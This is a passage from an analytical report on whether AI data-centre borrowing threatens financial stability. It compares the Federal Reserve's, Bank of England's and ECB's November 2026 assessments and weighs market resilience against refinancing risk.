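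This would probably be temporary. Investors usually buy Treasuries in a slump, and the Fed can buy bonds if trading breaks down. It would matter most to a borrower whose debt matured in those weeks, and an extension of a few months would solve the problem.

High long-term yields also weaken lenders, which the debt-capacity formula leaves out. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* points out that higher rates reduce the value of the fixed-rate assets that financial firms hold, which could lead them to supply less credit. 樊 reports that banks still had large losses of this kind in the autumn, and that these losses were sensitive to further changes in long-term rates. Lenders with losses on their old bonds may ask for a higher coverage ratio on new loans, which can cost a developer as much as the rise in yields.

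### What the central banks concluded in November 2026

The three central banks that published stability reports in November all describe banks as strong and worry more about the funds and companies outside the banking system. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to the links between the two.

The **Federal Reserve** judged overall business and household debt to be moderate, along with the risk that financial firms would lose their funding. Banks reported capital close to historical highs. The Fed was concerned about high share prices, record hedge-fund leverage and the complicated guarantees behind data-centre debt. Spreads on corporate bonds were still below their long-run median, so investors were demanding little extra yield to cover the risk of default.

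The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, said on 16 November that its staff had begun modelling AI scenarios, including one in which the technology disappoints (Lichtenberg). Market contacts in the New York Fed's survey named AI most often as a worry, but according to 樊 they thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could do the most damage. The survey measures what worries investors and does not estimate how likely those events are.

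The **Bank of England** gave the strongest warning about contagion. It said that the speed and complexity of AI financing were making it "increasingly likely for stress in one area to propagate to another", and that several weaknesses might cause trouble at once. It expects AI companies to need more money in 2027 and to raise it from more parts of the financial system. But it also found that recent market falls had spread little and that the UK financial system had been resilient.

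The Bank's decisions fit that milder reading. Alongside the report, it set out measures to cut British lenders' capital requirements by a further 0.3 percentage points, which Faisal says would free about £100 billion for lending. A regulator that expected AI losses to reach its banks soon would probably not let them hold less capital. But if the Bank's warning proved right, the cut would leave British banks with less capital to absorb losses.

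The **ECB** thinks euro-area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, but that losses could reach them through other financial firms. It considers some of those firms more vulnerable, and the rules that protect the system from them less developed (EconoTimes, *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability*, 2026). It also says that competition from cheaper models and worries about financing could upset the "ambitious earnings expectations" behind AI share prices (The Brussels Times, *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil*, 2026). Cheaper models could hurt lenders even if AI use did not fall, because they could reduce rents and shorten the useful life of expensive chips.

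Events in November gave some evidence of resilience. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, and prices then partly recovered, according to Morningstar. Hedge funds cut their borrowing, which made the falls larger, but the Bank found no significant effect on broader markets. Investment-grade spreads were still low at the end of the month, despite two years of heavy AI borrowing.

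Lenders also still distinguished good security from bad, as the gap in cost between CoreWeave's notes and its Meta-backed loan showed. In a general panic, both would have become much more expensive.

The size of the data-centre build-out is another, weaker reason for calm. Torsten Slok of Apollo wrote in August that the housing boom, at its peak of 6.6% of GDP, was more than twice as large as the build-out so far, according to The Star. Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032 would bring the build-out to more than half of that peak. The housing boom also did its damage through mortgages that banks and households held with very little capital behind them, whereas the largest AI builders have far stronger finances.

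However, a week of falling share prices tests whether investors will hold AI debt, not whether they will refinance it, and very little of it came due that week. An investor who bought a five-year note in 2026 can wait for the price to recover, but when a construction loan matures, the borrower has to repay the bank or get it to agree to an extension. CoreWeave's $11 billion of principal due in 2027 will be an early test of refinancing, although customers' payments should cover much of it. The Vantage loans will be a harder test because nearly all of the $38 billion has to come from new lenders.
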